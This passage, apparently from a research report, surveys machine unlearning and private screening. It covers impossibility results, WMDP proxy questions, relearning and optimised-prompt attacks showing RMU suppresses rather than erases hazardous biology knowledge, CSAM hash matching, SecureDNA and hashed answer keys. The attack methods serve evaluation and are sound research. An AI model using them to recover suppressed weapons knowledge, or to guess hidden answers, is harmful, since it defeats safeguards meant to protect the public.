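To prove this, Radić and colleagues divide the line into n equal stretches and place one example at random in each. If a request removes the smallest positive, the right answer is the second smallest. If it removes the two smallest, the right answer is the third, and so on. Each new answer could be at any of N/n positions, and the earlier answers don't help predict it. The model must therefore contain information about all m answers. If m is half the dataset, that is a large share of the information in the data.

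Unlearning can require stored information even when the model itself carries none about its dataset. Ridge regression, a common way of fitting a line to data, can produce a model whose coefficients are all zero because examples with opposite labels cancel out. In the paper's construction, perfect forget-only unlearning of single examples from such a model would still require storing at least (n/8) × log₂ 3 bits for n examples, or about a fifth of a bit per example.

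So a company that wanted to delete one person's data in this way might have to build models that hold more information about everyone else. But the bound above applies to the learner that keeps the smallest positive, not to every method of finding a boundary. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2023) proved in *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* that another way of learning such boundaries supports exact deletion with little stored information, and the company could choose that learner instead.

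Nobody has worked out the bound for a large language model. These models memorise a lot of their training data, but Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearner could use the memorised data for certified deletion.

The theorem also doesn't rule out methods like CUT. If a developer only needs the simple learner to stop revealing the number 3, almost any other answer will do, regardless of whether retraining would have given 5 or 8. CUT needs its forget set for a more practical reason. It has to process dangerous text to identify which activations to change.

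### Replacing the retained data

Companies often don't have the training data that a model should retain, because they deleted it to save space or comply with the law, or because another organisation trained the model. Researchers have found several ways to remove knowledge without this data, but nearly all of these methods still require access to the items the model is meant to forget.

| Method | What it does without | What it still needs | Main cost |
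|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Nothing | All the retained data, and a record of what to leave out | Computation |
| CUT or RMU | Most of the training data | Dangerous text and some harmless text | Damage to related knowledge, and no guarantee |
| Tickets | A central copy of the retained data | The deleted items and their owners' tickets | Owners must keep the tickets |
| Surrogate data | The retained data | The deleted items and a similar dataset | Added noise |
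| Source-free estimate | The retained data and any substitute for it | The deleted items | An assumption that may be false |

#### Tickets

Ghazi and colleagues propose a scheme in which the learner gives each contributor a small file called a ticket for their item. To have an item deleted, its contributor must hand back both the item and the ticket.

Suppose four people contribute the positives 3, 5, 9 and 12, and the learner groups them into the pairs (3, 5) and (9, 12). The ticket for 3 records its partner, 5, and the smallest number in the other pair, 9. When the owner of 3 leaves, the unlearner takes the smaller of the two, which is 5. If the first pair had been (3, 8), the ticket would have recorded 8 and 9, and the answer would have been 8. The ticket supplies the information missing from the forget-only example.

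With more people, the learner groups the pairs into fours, the fours into eights and so on, and each ticket has one entry per level. A million people would each need only about 20 entries. The total stored information still grows with the number of people, but no one has to hold much of it.

Tickets contain information about other people's data, as the 5 in this example does, so Ghazi and colleagues suggest they could be encrypted. The method works only for certain simple models, and the proofs cover one round of training followed by one deletion request. It also relies on data owners keeping their tickets and wanting their data removed. A developer trying to remove weapons research would have to get tickets back from authors who may not know their papers were in the training data.

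#### Surrogate data and noise

Basaran and colleagues replace the retained data with a surrogate, such as a public dataset with similar statistics. Let w be the trained model's parameters, n the number of training items, m the number to forget and g the gradient of the error on the forgotten items. The method makes a single correction:

w_new = w + (m / (n − m)) × H⁻¹ × g

H describes how sharply the error on the retained data curves as the parameters change. The method estimates it from the surrogate and subtracts the forgotten items' share. It then adds random noise to hide any remaining difference from the retrained model. The standard deviation of the noise is

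σ = (Δ / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

where Δ is an upper limit on the distance between the corrected parameters and the retrained ones. The less the surrogate resembles the original data, the larger Δ becomes and the more noise the method has to add. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8 times Δ.

The proof assumes that the error forms a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, which is true of some simple classifiers but not of neural networks in general. It also assumes that the company knows how much the surrogate differs from the original data. A company without the original data has to estimate this, which weakens the guarantee.

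An experiment by Basaran and colleagues shows how privacy deletion differs from removing dangerous knowledge. They deleted a tenth of the images used to train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A classifier retrained without those images still labelled 76.0% of them correctly, compared with 75.8% for the classifier that had unlearned them. This near match is a good result for privacy. If the images had stood for weapons knowledge, both classifiers would have failed, because they could still label most of the images correctly.

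#### Estimates without other data

Ahmed and colleagues estimate the same curvature from only the trained model and the forgotten items. Their method makes many small changes to the parameters and measures how each change affects the error on the forgotten items. They use this in place of the effect on the retained data, which they don't have, and assume that the two are close.

If the two effects never differ by more than η, the error in the estimated curvature is at most

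2η√d / (d + 2)

where d is the number of parameters. The guarantee covers linear classifiers, and the researchers extend the method to neural networks by using a linear approximation of the network.

The method works only when its assumption is roughly true, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. In the example with 5 and 8, the model and the forgotten item are identical in both cases, so no experiment on them could show which dataset was the real one. The assumption is most plausible when the forgotten items are a random sample of the training data. It is much less plausible for a set of weapons documents, which a developer would choose because they differ from the rest of the data.

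## Testing for forgotten knowledge without teaching it again

Testing whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge requires questions and an answer key, so publishing the test for other researchers may reveal that knowledge. Testing can also teach the model that knowledge again, in which case a correct answer no longer shows that the unlearning failed.

### Asking about something nearby

Li and colleagues tried to avoid publishing dangerous information by using proxy questions, which ask about knowledge closely related to it. Their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, published in 2024, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them.

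The writers first set out the steps an attacker would have to take, then wrote questions about knowledge that would help at each step. They wanted material that was more specialised than a textbook's but stopped short of instructions. A question could be close to the hazard in three ways.

| Relation to the hazard | Example | Why it can stand in for the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | Research on enhancing known pathogens, which comes before developing new ones | A model that loses the earlier step should lose much of the later one |
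| Neighbour | Chemistry questions just short of the most sensitive ones on the same topic | Knowledge on either side of the boundary tends to go together |
| Component | One part of a cyberweapon, such as its trigger | An attacker needs all the parts |

At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. The team immediately removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those subjects for sensitive information. The team also took legal advice on US export controls, which restrict the sharing of some technical information.

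The review removed 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues kept them private to test whether the public questions were a good proxy for sensitive ones. Two open models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning with CUT.

This is useful evidence because CUT's forget set consisted of the papers behind the public questions, so the method might have removed only the proxy facts. But the private questions may have come from the same papers. There are also only 122 of them, so a score near 30% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Someone still has to guard the private questions, unless a technique such as hashing lets testers use an answer key without reading it.

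A model with a low WMDP score probably lacks knowledge it would need to help build a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model might know many separate facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan, or it might have memorised the papers behind the questions without understanding them. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model would give an attacker useful help when the attacker needed it.

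### Retraining a model to see what comes back

A low score can also mean that the model still has the knowledge but no longer shows it. In a relearning test, researchers train the unlearned model a little more and ask the questions again. If its score recovers after very little training, the knowledge was probably never removed.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran such tests on a Zephyr-7B model from which RMU, the later version of CUT, had supposedly removed hazardous knowledge. They used a 1,273-question version of the biology test.

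| Zephyr-7B | Score on hazardous biology |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4% |
| After unlearning | 29.9% |
| After training on 5 samples from the forget set | 62.4% |
| After training on 10 harmless samples from the retain set | 61.6% |

Either kind of training restored more than 90% of the lost accuracy. Łucki and colleagues concluded that RMU mostly hides knowledge instead of erasing it.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, question what such tests show. They attribute the rise from 29.9% to 62.4% to training on five harmless samples, but according to Łucki and colleagues' table, those five came from the forget set. This matters because text from the forget set could contain some of the answers, though five abstracts could hardly contain many of them. The model got about 400 more questions right after training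 on the five abstracts, and the gain was nearly as large when it was trained on ten harmless samples instead.

### When the test teaches the answers

Ten samples can't contain 400 facts, but they might still improve a model's score in some other way. Feng and colleagues showed this with TOFU, a widely used set of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They turned it into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them.

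The model's accuracy rose significantly on questions it had not trained on, even though facts about one invented author shouldn't help with questions about another. Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental patterns in the data. The right options might differ in style from the wrong ones, for instance, or the model might have become better at multiple-choice tests. If an unlearned model improved in the same way, a tester could easily mistake the improvement for recovered knowledge.

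The experiment reveals a problem with TOFU but doesn't show that WMDP has the same one. To check that, researchers need to give the same extra training to a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar comparison using Wikipedia text, and only the models with suppressed knowledge regained it. This supports Łucki and colleagues' conclusion, at least for training on unrelated text.

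Other research also suggests that harmless training brings back knowledge the model still has. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on texts with sentence structures similar to the forgotten material brought back much more of it than training on texts about the same topic. A shared sentence structure can't supply a missing fact, although it might help a model produce answers in the expected form.

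#### How much a prompt can carry

Testers can also try to recover knowledge without changing the model's parameters. They use software to search for a string of text that, when placed before a question, makes the model more likely to answer correctly. Łucki and colleagues tuned such a string on six questions, and it raised the unlearned model's score from 29.9% to 53.9%.

Feng and colleagues object that the prompt might itself contain the answers. Identifying one option out of four takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For about 1,300 questions, with 55% answered correctly, they estimate that the answers carry

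1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so a prompt of 100 tokens can carry up to

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The prompt therefore has enough room for the answers. It may have more than enough, because a model can get some questions right by guessing. A model that knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 55%, and the answers it knew would take only 1,040 bits.

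This calculation shows only that the prompt could have carried the answers. For that to happen, the search would have had to find a string that encoded them, and the model would have had to decode the right one for each question. The six tuning questions directly supplied only 12 bits of answers. The search could also have drawn on the original model, which it used as a guide and which knew many of the answers, but nobody has shown that the answers reached the prompt this way.

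Capacity is also too strict a standard to apply generally. Retraining can change billions of parameters, which have room for far more than 1,430 bits even if the training text is ten harmless paragraphs. The tester's input sets a tighter limit, because retraining can't add more information about the answers than the training text and the tester's other choices contain.

Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised the answers, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prompt on it. When they gave this prompt to an untouched copy of the original model, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Nobody had removed any knowledge from that copy, so the prompt could not have raised the score by recovering unlearned knowledge.

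They conclude that an optimised prompt can inject knowledge. But the untouched model may have known more than its first score showed, and the prompt may have helped it use that knowledge or follow the test format. Optimising another prompt on a model that had not memorised the answers would help settle this. If the score rose by the same amount, the memorised answers probably weren't the cause. Either way, a higher score with an optimised prompt is weak evidence that unlearning has failed.

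### The answer depends on how the tester asks

The 53.9% result also depends on how answers were marked. Feng and colleagues took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigned the highest probability. When they had the model write an answer instead, the same kind of prompt led to a score of only 26.3%. An attacker who wanted a usable explanation would therefore gain much less than one would expect from the higher score.

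Testers can rank unlearning methods differently for the same reason. Feng and colleagues compared RMU with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from answers it should no longer give. They searched for short prompts that would draw out the right answer and counted how often they succeeded. Both methods made the right answer harder to draw out when the model only had to choose a letter. When the model had to write the answer, RMU still made this harder, but NPO made it easier than before unlearning.

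*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) makes a similar criticism of multiple-choice scores. A model that no longer picks the right letter may have lost either the fact or the ability to answer anything coherently. The paper therefore adds open-ended questions, including some outside the forget set to check for general damage.

Simple questions can also make unlearning look more successful than it was. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), researchers reworded the questions that the unlearning methods had trained on. For three common methods, 77–87% of the resulting models still showed the supposedly forgotten knowledge when asked the reworded questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as asking for the capital of the country where someone was born instead of asking where they were born. For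 most models and methods, these questions recovered more of the knowledge than direct ones did.

Rewording a question adds very little information about the answer, so it is hard to blame these results on the test teaching the model.

### Putting in as little as possible

Feng and colleagues propose two principles for testing unlearned models. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little information as possible to the model. They recommend that testers set and disclose an "injection budget", for example by counting the bits a prompt can carry or measuring how much retraining improves answers it should not affect. They acknowledge that both measures are rough. The second principle is to test a model in the ways people will use it.

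*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows that whether a suppressed secret returns can depend on the training text. Researchers edited small models to suppress a secret and then tried to bring it back. It returned within one to three steps when they trained the models on the secret itself. When they instead trained an edited model on background text that didn't contain the secret, its probability stayed below 0.3% for all fifty steps.

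According to the paper, a secret that returns after one training step was never removed, and a separate probe of the model's activations supports this. The relearning result alone could not establish it, because the training supplied the secret. Even the unedited model needed two steps to reach the recovery threshold, so the number of steps is weak evidence of what the edited models still contained.

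Researchers still sometimes train models on the same facts they then test. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on 40 of 400 forgotten examples and then measured recovery on all 400, so part of the recovery comes directly from teaching the 40. Every model received the same training, so the test can still compare methods, but it is a poor measure of how much knowledge any one model had kept.

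### Holding some facts back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed a test that follows this principle. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and ask it about the others. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. For example, you can't work out the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain from the year Pac-Man came out.

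If T is the set of facts for retraining and V the set held back for the test, the steps are:

1. Unlearn both T and V.
2. Train the unlearned model on T.
3. Ask about V.

If unlearning only suppressed the facts, training on T may weaken the suppression of V as well. If unlearning erased them, training on T won't help the model recover V. The tester can also train for longer than in most relearning tests, because more training on T doesn't supply the facts in V.

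Deeb and Roger define complete removal in terms of the model's parameters. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final parameters should not depend on which year was correct. With Y as the answer, θ as the trained parameters and U as the unlearning method, this means

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Researchers can't measure this directly for a large model, so accuracy on V serves as a substitute.

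They tested three unlearning methods on Meta's Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and a method that increases the model's error on the forget set while preserving its performance on other text. For each collection, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. They measured success with

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining)

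For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, provided unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that it ruined the model's general performance, retraining still recovered much of the knowledge.

The recovery rate overstates the result a little, because a model that knows nothing would get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which regains about four-fifths of the original's lead over guessing. Deeb and Roger also chose the training settings that scored best on V, which may have raised the figures slightly. Neither effect is large enough to change the conclusion.

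#### Keeping the facts independent

The test works only if T doesn't help with V, and the original WMDP doesn't meet this requirement. Some of its questions are near duplicates, and others test the same skill with different details. Deeb and Roger filtered it aggressively, keeping only 785 of 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

They also made up birth years for random names, so that knowing some of the years wouldn't help a model work out the others. To check this, they took a model that had never learned the birth years, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Most of that gap could be chance, especially since this was the best of several attempts.

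An earlier version of this dataset accidentally included a few names twice with different birth years. With that version, retraining recovered the information after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and for two of the three methods most of the information no longer came back.

Because the birth years in the corrected dataset were invented, the researchers had to teach them to the model in a short extra round of training before unlearning them. The recovery rate for two methods was then below 35%, compared with at least 88% for facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that the extra training makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to undo. If so, tests with invented facts may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

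Tests with invented facts are therefore clean but somewhat artificial. Facts from pretraining are more realistic, but it is harder to be sure they are independent or to find a model that never learned them.

#### What the held-out test can miss

A model could pass this test and still retain the facts if it hid each one separately, because exposing some might not expose the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create this situation by training a model to hide some invented birth years while still giving others. Unlearning reduced its accuracy on the hidden ones to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. They are unsure whether more natural forms of hiding would behave the same way.

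The test also works only for independent facts. A skill like programming doesn't divide into these, so practising some tasks will improve performance on others whether or not the model remembers anything.

Holding facts back from retraining does not prevent exposure during testing, and may increase it, because the tester needs an answer key for the held-back set, V, and a larger set of forgotten facts to retrain the model. This is acceptable with proxy questions, but testing real weapons knowledge would require hundreds of dangerous facts.

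Researchers still use the design. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies it to WMDP and a collection of historical dates. The paper also compares models that had the same score after unlearning, because a 20-point rise means something different for a model that starts at 30% than for one that starts at 50%.

### Comparing with a model that never knew

Another way to account for what the test teaches is to run it on a model that never had the knowledge and subtract the result:

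excess recovery = recovery of the unlearned model − recovery of the model that never knew

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applies this kind of test to image classifiers that have unlearned one category of picture. A classifier may relearn a category quickly just because it is good at recognising pictures in general, so the test includes comparison models. On two standard collections, many unlearned models recovered more than the comparison models did, which suggests they had kept something specific to the category. On a third, the difference was more often absent or negative.

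For a large language model, the comparison is usually impractical. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes retraining a modern language model without the forget set as computationally infeasible. Researchers can make the comparison with small models or invented facts, but the results may not carry over to the models people use.

A comparison model can also show whether the test is too weak to find anything. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers retrained several unlearned models and a comparison model that had been trained only on the retained data. With one common training procedure, none of the models recovered anything, so the test could not distinguish good unlearning from bad. Training too gently also recovered nothing, and training too aggressively destroyed the models.

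In the same experiments, training on the forgotten examples was much more effective than training on indirect substitutes. This is a problem for minimal information injection, because the text that adds the least information may also be the least likely to expose hidden knowledge. If a tester uses only harmless text and recovers nothing, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

A model can also resist retraining because unlearning has broken it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned models and tested them on WMDP. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points. Some models regained very little, but their general abilities had already collapsed, so their resistance did not count as successful unlearning.

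### Testing without retraining

Some newer methods only examine the model as it is, so they teach it nothing. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measures how accessible forgotten concepts still are in a model's internal activations. Across a set of unlearned models, one version of this measure had a rank correlation of 0.71 with how much knowledge returned in later retraining. The measure is a useful warning sign, but a correlation of this size leaves many exceptions, and the tester still has to specify which concepts to look for.

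Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, look for traces that a group of training items leaves in a model. Training on the items together makes the model's responses to them slightly dependent on one another. The researchers split the group in half, measure the statistical dependence between the model's responses to the two halves, and compare the result with those for groups known to be inside or outside the training data.

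The tests mainly used image classifiers. With groups of 2,000 images from CIFAR-10 and one type of network, the method almost always correctly identified whether a model had trained on a group. With 400 images and a simpler network, it was much less reliable.

The method is better suited to privacy than to dangerous knowledge. It can indicate whether particular items influenced a model, but a model might have learned the same dangerous fact from another document. Like Ahmed and colleagues' unlearning method, it also suits a random sample of the training data better than a chosen set of weapons documents. The tester doesn't need an answer key but still has to run the forgotten data through the model, and so must have that data.

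## Screening against material the screener may not see

A safeguard can check for dangerous material without a readable copy of it if someone else holds the original and supplies something to compare against. The NNSA's nuclear indicators worked roughly this way, although Anthropic's staff could read them. In the designs below, the screener can't read the list it checks against, and in some of them the keeper of the list can't read the content being screened.

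### Fingerprints of known abuse images

A social network can't legally keep a collection of child sexual abuse images to compare with what its users upload. It can keep fingerprints of them. Perceptual hashing computes a short fingerprint from the way an image looks, so that a resized copy gets nearly the same fingerprint as the original. In a simple version, the fingerprint h(x) is a string of bits, and software flags an uploaded image x if, for some listed image y,

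distance(h(x), h(y)) ≤ τ

where the distance is the number of positions at which the two strings differ. Raising τ catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

Microsoft's PhotoDNA is a well-known system of this type. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, most US institutions are not allowed to view abuse images even to verify them, so researchers often rely on such fingerprints. The originals stay with police and specialist child protection bodies, whose staff still have to look at them, much as the workers in Kenya had to read the passages they labelled.

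In the UK, the Child Abuse Image Database holds millions of files from police investigations. The Home Office's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 describes a scan that compares a traveller's phone with the database in about 15 seconds. If the scan finds a match, the border officer receives an alert but not the image. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent. The Home Office says 70% of them yielded useful intelligence, a third of which was relevant to child protection. The factsheet gives no rate of false matches.

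An alert means only that a file on the phone resembles one on the list. The traveller can't inspect the list, but police can open the flagged file, so they should discover a false match when they investigate. A company that closes an account because of a match can't check the image itself if it isn't allowed to look at it. Missing entries are harder to discover because the scan detects only known files, so a newly made image raises no alert.

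### The LAION-5B audit

Fingerprints also make it possible to search a collection that nobody has fully examined. LAION-5B is an index of about 5.8 billion online images, which developers have used to train image generators. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, led an audit of it, and Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published the results. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.)

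The researchers looked for matches without viewing any abuse images and reported the matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then confirmed them where possible, according to IT World Canada. The audit found more than 3,000 suspected images, and 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned'* (2024) puts the number of confirmed cases at 1,008. That is about one in 5.8 million images in the index. The remaining suspected images may include both false alarms and abuse images that nobody could check.

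The real number is probably higher than 1,008, since fingerprints can find only images that a child protection body has already catalogued. Even a small number can do harm. The Stanford group told Fortune (2023) that the images probably influenced what AI tools could generate, and that their presence in the index reinforced the abuse of victims who appeared there repeatedly.

LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, took its datasets offline in December 2023 and later released a version with thousands of links removed. It could not remove the links from copies that other people already had. Thiel's report recommended that anyone collecting images for a future dataset check them against known lists, or work with a child protection body that can.

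### Images that match no fingerprint

An image generator can produce a new abuse image whose fingerprint will match nothing on the list. Thiel's *Generative ML and CSAM* (2023) described people using open models to make such images. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse images online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos. The Home Office calls this a 26,385% increase, which implies the IWF identified 13 the year before.

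Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, announced new rules in November 2026 in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*. The rules extend fingerprint matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. Large platforms will also have to look for abuse images that nobody has fingerprinted, though only in content that users share publicly. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

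Recognising new abuse images requires some kind of classifier, and its developers need abuse images, or something close to them, to build and test it. A platform that matches fingerprints does not need such images, but it can only detect images that someone has already found.

Encryption creates a different gap, because the platform can't read the messages it carries. A phone could compare images with a list before encrypting them. Apple announced a system like this in 2021 but shelved it in 2022 after criticism. Ofcom says the Online Safety Act gives it no power to regulate devices. It can order a company to use accredited detection software, even for private messages, but as of mid-November it had not announced any accredited tools.

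#### Permission to test image models

A developer who tests whether a model can produce abuse images, and gets it to produce one, has created an illegal image. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, acknowledged that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they try to test for this. As a result, they can't tell when a safeguard fails or whether a fix has worked.

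The government proposed to let ministers authorise particular testers. An earlier draft of the bill had covered only child sexual abuse images, but Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new version would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 includes this power, which came into force on 29 June 2026. The power protects no one until ministers write regulations that create the legal defence and Parliament approves them. Ministers can then authorise individual testers without a further vote. The regulations may let ministers set conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission, and may make it a crime to break the conditions.

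The same Act creates an offence of making or possessing a model adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force by August 2026, but it is already on the list of offences for which ministers can provide a testing defence.

Once the scheme operates, a few authorised testers will be able to hold material that remains illegal for everyone else. This shifts the exposure to those testers and gives developers a lawful way to find failures. A developer without authorisation may have to accept a tester's verdict without seeing the images behind it, so another authorised person would have to look at any borderline image in dispute.

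### Screening DNA orders without reading them

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that synthesise it. A few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin, so many companies check orders against a list of hazards. An order can be a trade secret, and the list could draw attention to threats that few people know about.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system designed to hide both the customer's order and the list of hazards. The customer orders from the synthesis company as usual. Software at the company divides the order into short overlapping stretches, which the system compares with stretches from known hazards and their predicted variants.

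An ordinary hash would not keep the stretches private. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length code that is hard to reverse, but someone can hash every plausible short sequence and look for a matching code. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this for everyone except whoever holds the key. SecureDNA therefore divides the key among several separate keyservers, so that neither the company nor the database has it. The keyservers help with the calculation without learning what they are hashing.

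In a standard form of this technique, the company's software converts a stretch s into a number M(s), chooses a random number β and sends the keyservers

a = M(s)^β

The keyservers use their secret key k to return a^k. The software then removes the effect of β:

(a^k)^(1/β) = M(s)^k

The company now has the keyed hash but not the key. The keyservers received only a, which looks random without β. The calculation uses a number system in which nobody knows a practical way to work backwards to k or β.

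Baum and colleagues give an example with five keyservers, any three of which can do the calculation together. Two can therefore be offline without stopping the service, and an attacker who takes over two learns nothing about the key. The servers also replace their shares of the key regularly, for instance every two weeks, so an attacker would have to compromise three of them within the same period.

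The company sends the finished hashes to a database server, which holds the hazards in the same hashed form.

| Party | What it handles | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis company | The readable order and its hashes | Whether the order matches a listed hazard |
| Keyservers | Disguised stretches of the order | How much DNA the company is screening |
| Database server | Hashes of the order and of the hazards | The order's length, and which hashed entries it matches |

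The server returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied". A synthesis company can treat this result as advice, but for a benchtop machine in a customer's laboratory it is final. The company also receives a signed and dated record of the database version used for the screening, which could help it show that it screened the order properly.

#### Who can read the list

Baum and colleagues write that "by design, no one" knows the full readable list. A scientist could add a newly discovered threat without revealing it to the servers or, optionally, to the other contributors. The scientist would still know that entry, so the readable list still exists, divided among its contributors.

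The independent review *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes a more centralised system, in which a curator fills a readable database and a foundation generates the key and issues the top-level certificates. The stronger claim may describe what the cryptography makes possible more than how people run the system. The difference also hasn't mattered much so far, because every entry in the version that Baum and colleagues describe was a publicly known hazard.

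Sherman and colleagues found that the system did not properly verify who was connecting to it, which in some circumstances could weaken the limits that protect the list. Version 1.1.0 fixed this. When they raised the problem, SecureDNA's team replied that keeping the list secret was not very important, since most hazards are already public. The team said secrecy did matter for the few new ones. The reviewers disagreed and pointed out that a much simpler design would do if the list didn't need to be secret.

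Each verdict reveals a little about a hidden list, because a refusal confirms that something in the order is on it. The keyservers limit how many hashes anyone can request, and the operators watch for unusual patterns of matches. These measures slow down anyone trying to reconstruct the list, but the system can't hide the verdict from the company that needs it.

#### False alarms and appeals

Baum and colleagues screened more than 67 million letters of DNA from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. About 0.86% of the sequences matched a potential hazard. The system would have refused just under half of these and allowed the rest with an alert.

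The researchers report no random false alarms. None of the DNA ordered for storing computer data raised a flag, and every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. But in 18% of the matches, the system refused a gene from a virus related to a listed one, which a biologist studying that virus might well consider a mistake. The orders also can't show how many hazards the system misses, which the researchers tested separately.

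If an order matches a public hazard, the customer can find out which one and dispute the match, but if it matches a secret entry, the customer might learn only that the system refused the order. They could still ask their institution's biosafety officer for an exemption, which can cover a whole organism or only the exact sequences in the order. The officer signs a digital token, and the database then ignores the exempted matches for that customer. For public hazards, the system also notifies the head of the laboratory and the institution's legal department.

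This form of appeal is useful because nobody has to reveal the list. The officer can judge whether the customer's work is legitimate, but might have to do so without knowing why the system flagged the order. An exemption also leaves the entry on the list, so a mistaken entry could keep blocking other people's orders.

#### Proteins that AI tools have redesigned

Screening DNA by exact match has much the same weakness as image fingerprints, because AI tools can design proteins that don't closely resemble any listed hazard. Baum and colleagues expect this to make DNA screening gradually less effective.

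In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues tested whether screening software could recognise harmful proteins after AI tools had redesigned them. Their detailed data could help developers improve the software, but could also help someone evade it. They published the general findings and placed the sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which reviews requests for access.

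Managed access of this kind keeps the hazardous data readable but restricts who may read it. Approved researchers can check the paper's claims in full, an advantage over a hashed list. Everyone else has to trust those researchers, and the institution has to judge applicants fairly and protect the data for as long as the data remains dangerous.

### Hashed answer keys

Testers could also use hashing to publish a dangerous-knowledge test without its answers. WMDP used proxy questions, but *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed asking about sensitive topics more directly and publishing only a hash of each correct answer.

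Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor then sends each expert the others' questions, and the experts hash their answers to those too. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree. This checks the quality of the answers without the auditor reading them. Anyone can then put the published questions to a model, hash its answers and compare the hashes with the experts'.

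The experts still hold the answers in readable form, and the questions are public. Bricman acknowledges that the questions could draw attention to dangerous topics. He suggests including many less sensitive questions to spread that attention, although a model's score would then be a weaker measure of the most dangerous knowledge.

The bigger weakness is guessing. Bricman gives the example of a yes-or-no question, whose answer anyone can find by hashing both words. A question with four options, like those in WMDP, takes at most four attempts. Deliberately slow hash functions raise the cost, and Bricman describes settings at which one processor core computes about one hash a minute. If there are N possible answers, each hash takes t minutes and the attacker has c cores, trying every answer takes

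N × t / c

minutes. At that speed, one core could recover a four-option answer in four minutes, and all 4,157 answers in a test the size of WMDP in less than 12 days. If an answer could be any of 100 million chemical names, the same core would need about 190 years to try them all.

Hashed keys therefore suit questions with obscure answers and no list of options. Even then, a language model could shorten the search considerably by ranking the most likely answers first. SecureDNA can limit guessing because its keyservers have to take part in every hash, but anyone who downloads a hashed answer key can guess for as long as they like.

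A matching hash also confirms that an answer is right. Someone whose model produces ten plausible answers, one of them correct, could use the key to identify the correct one. Anthropic's red-teamers also got a little of this confirmation, but the company controlled how often they could ask for it.

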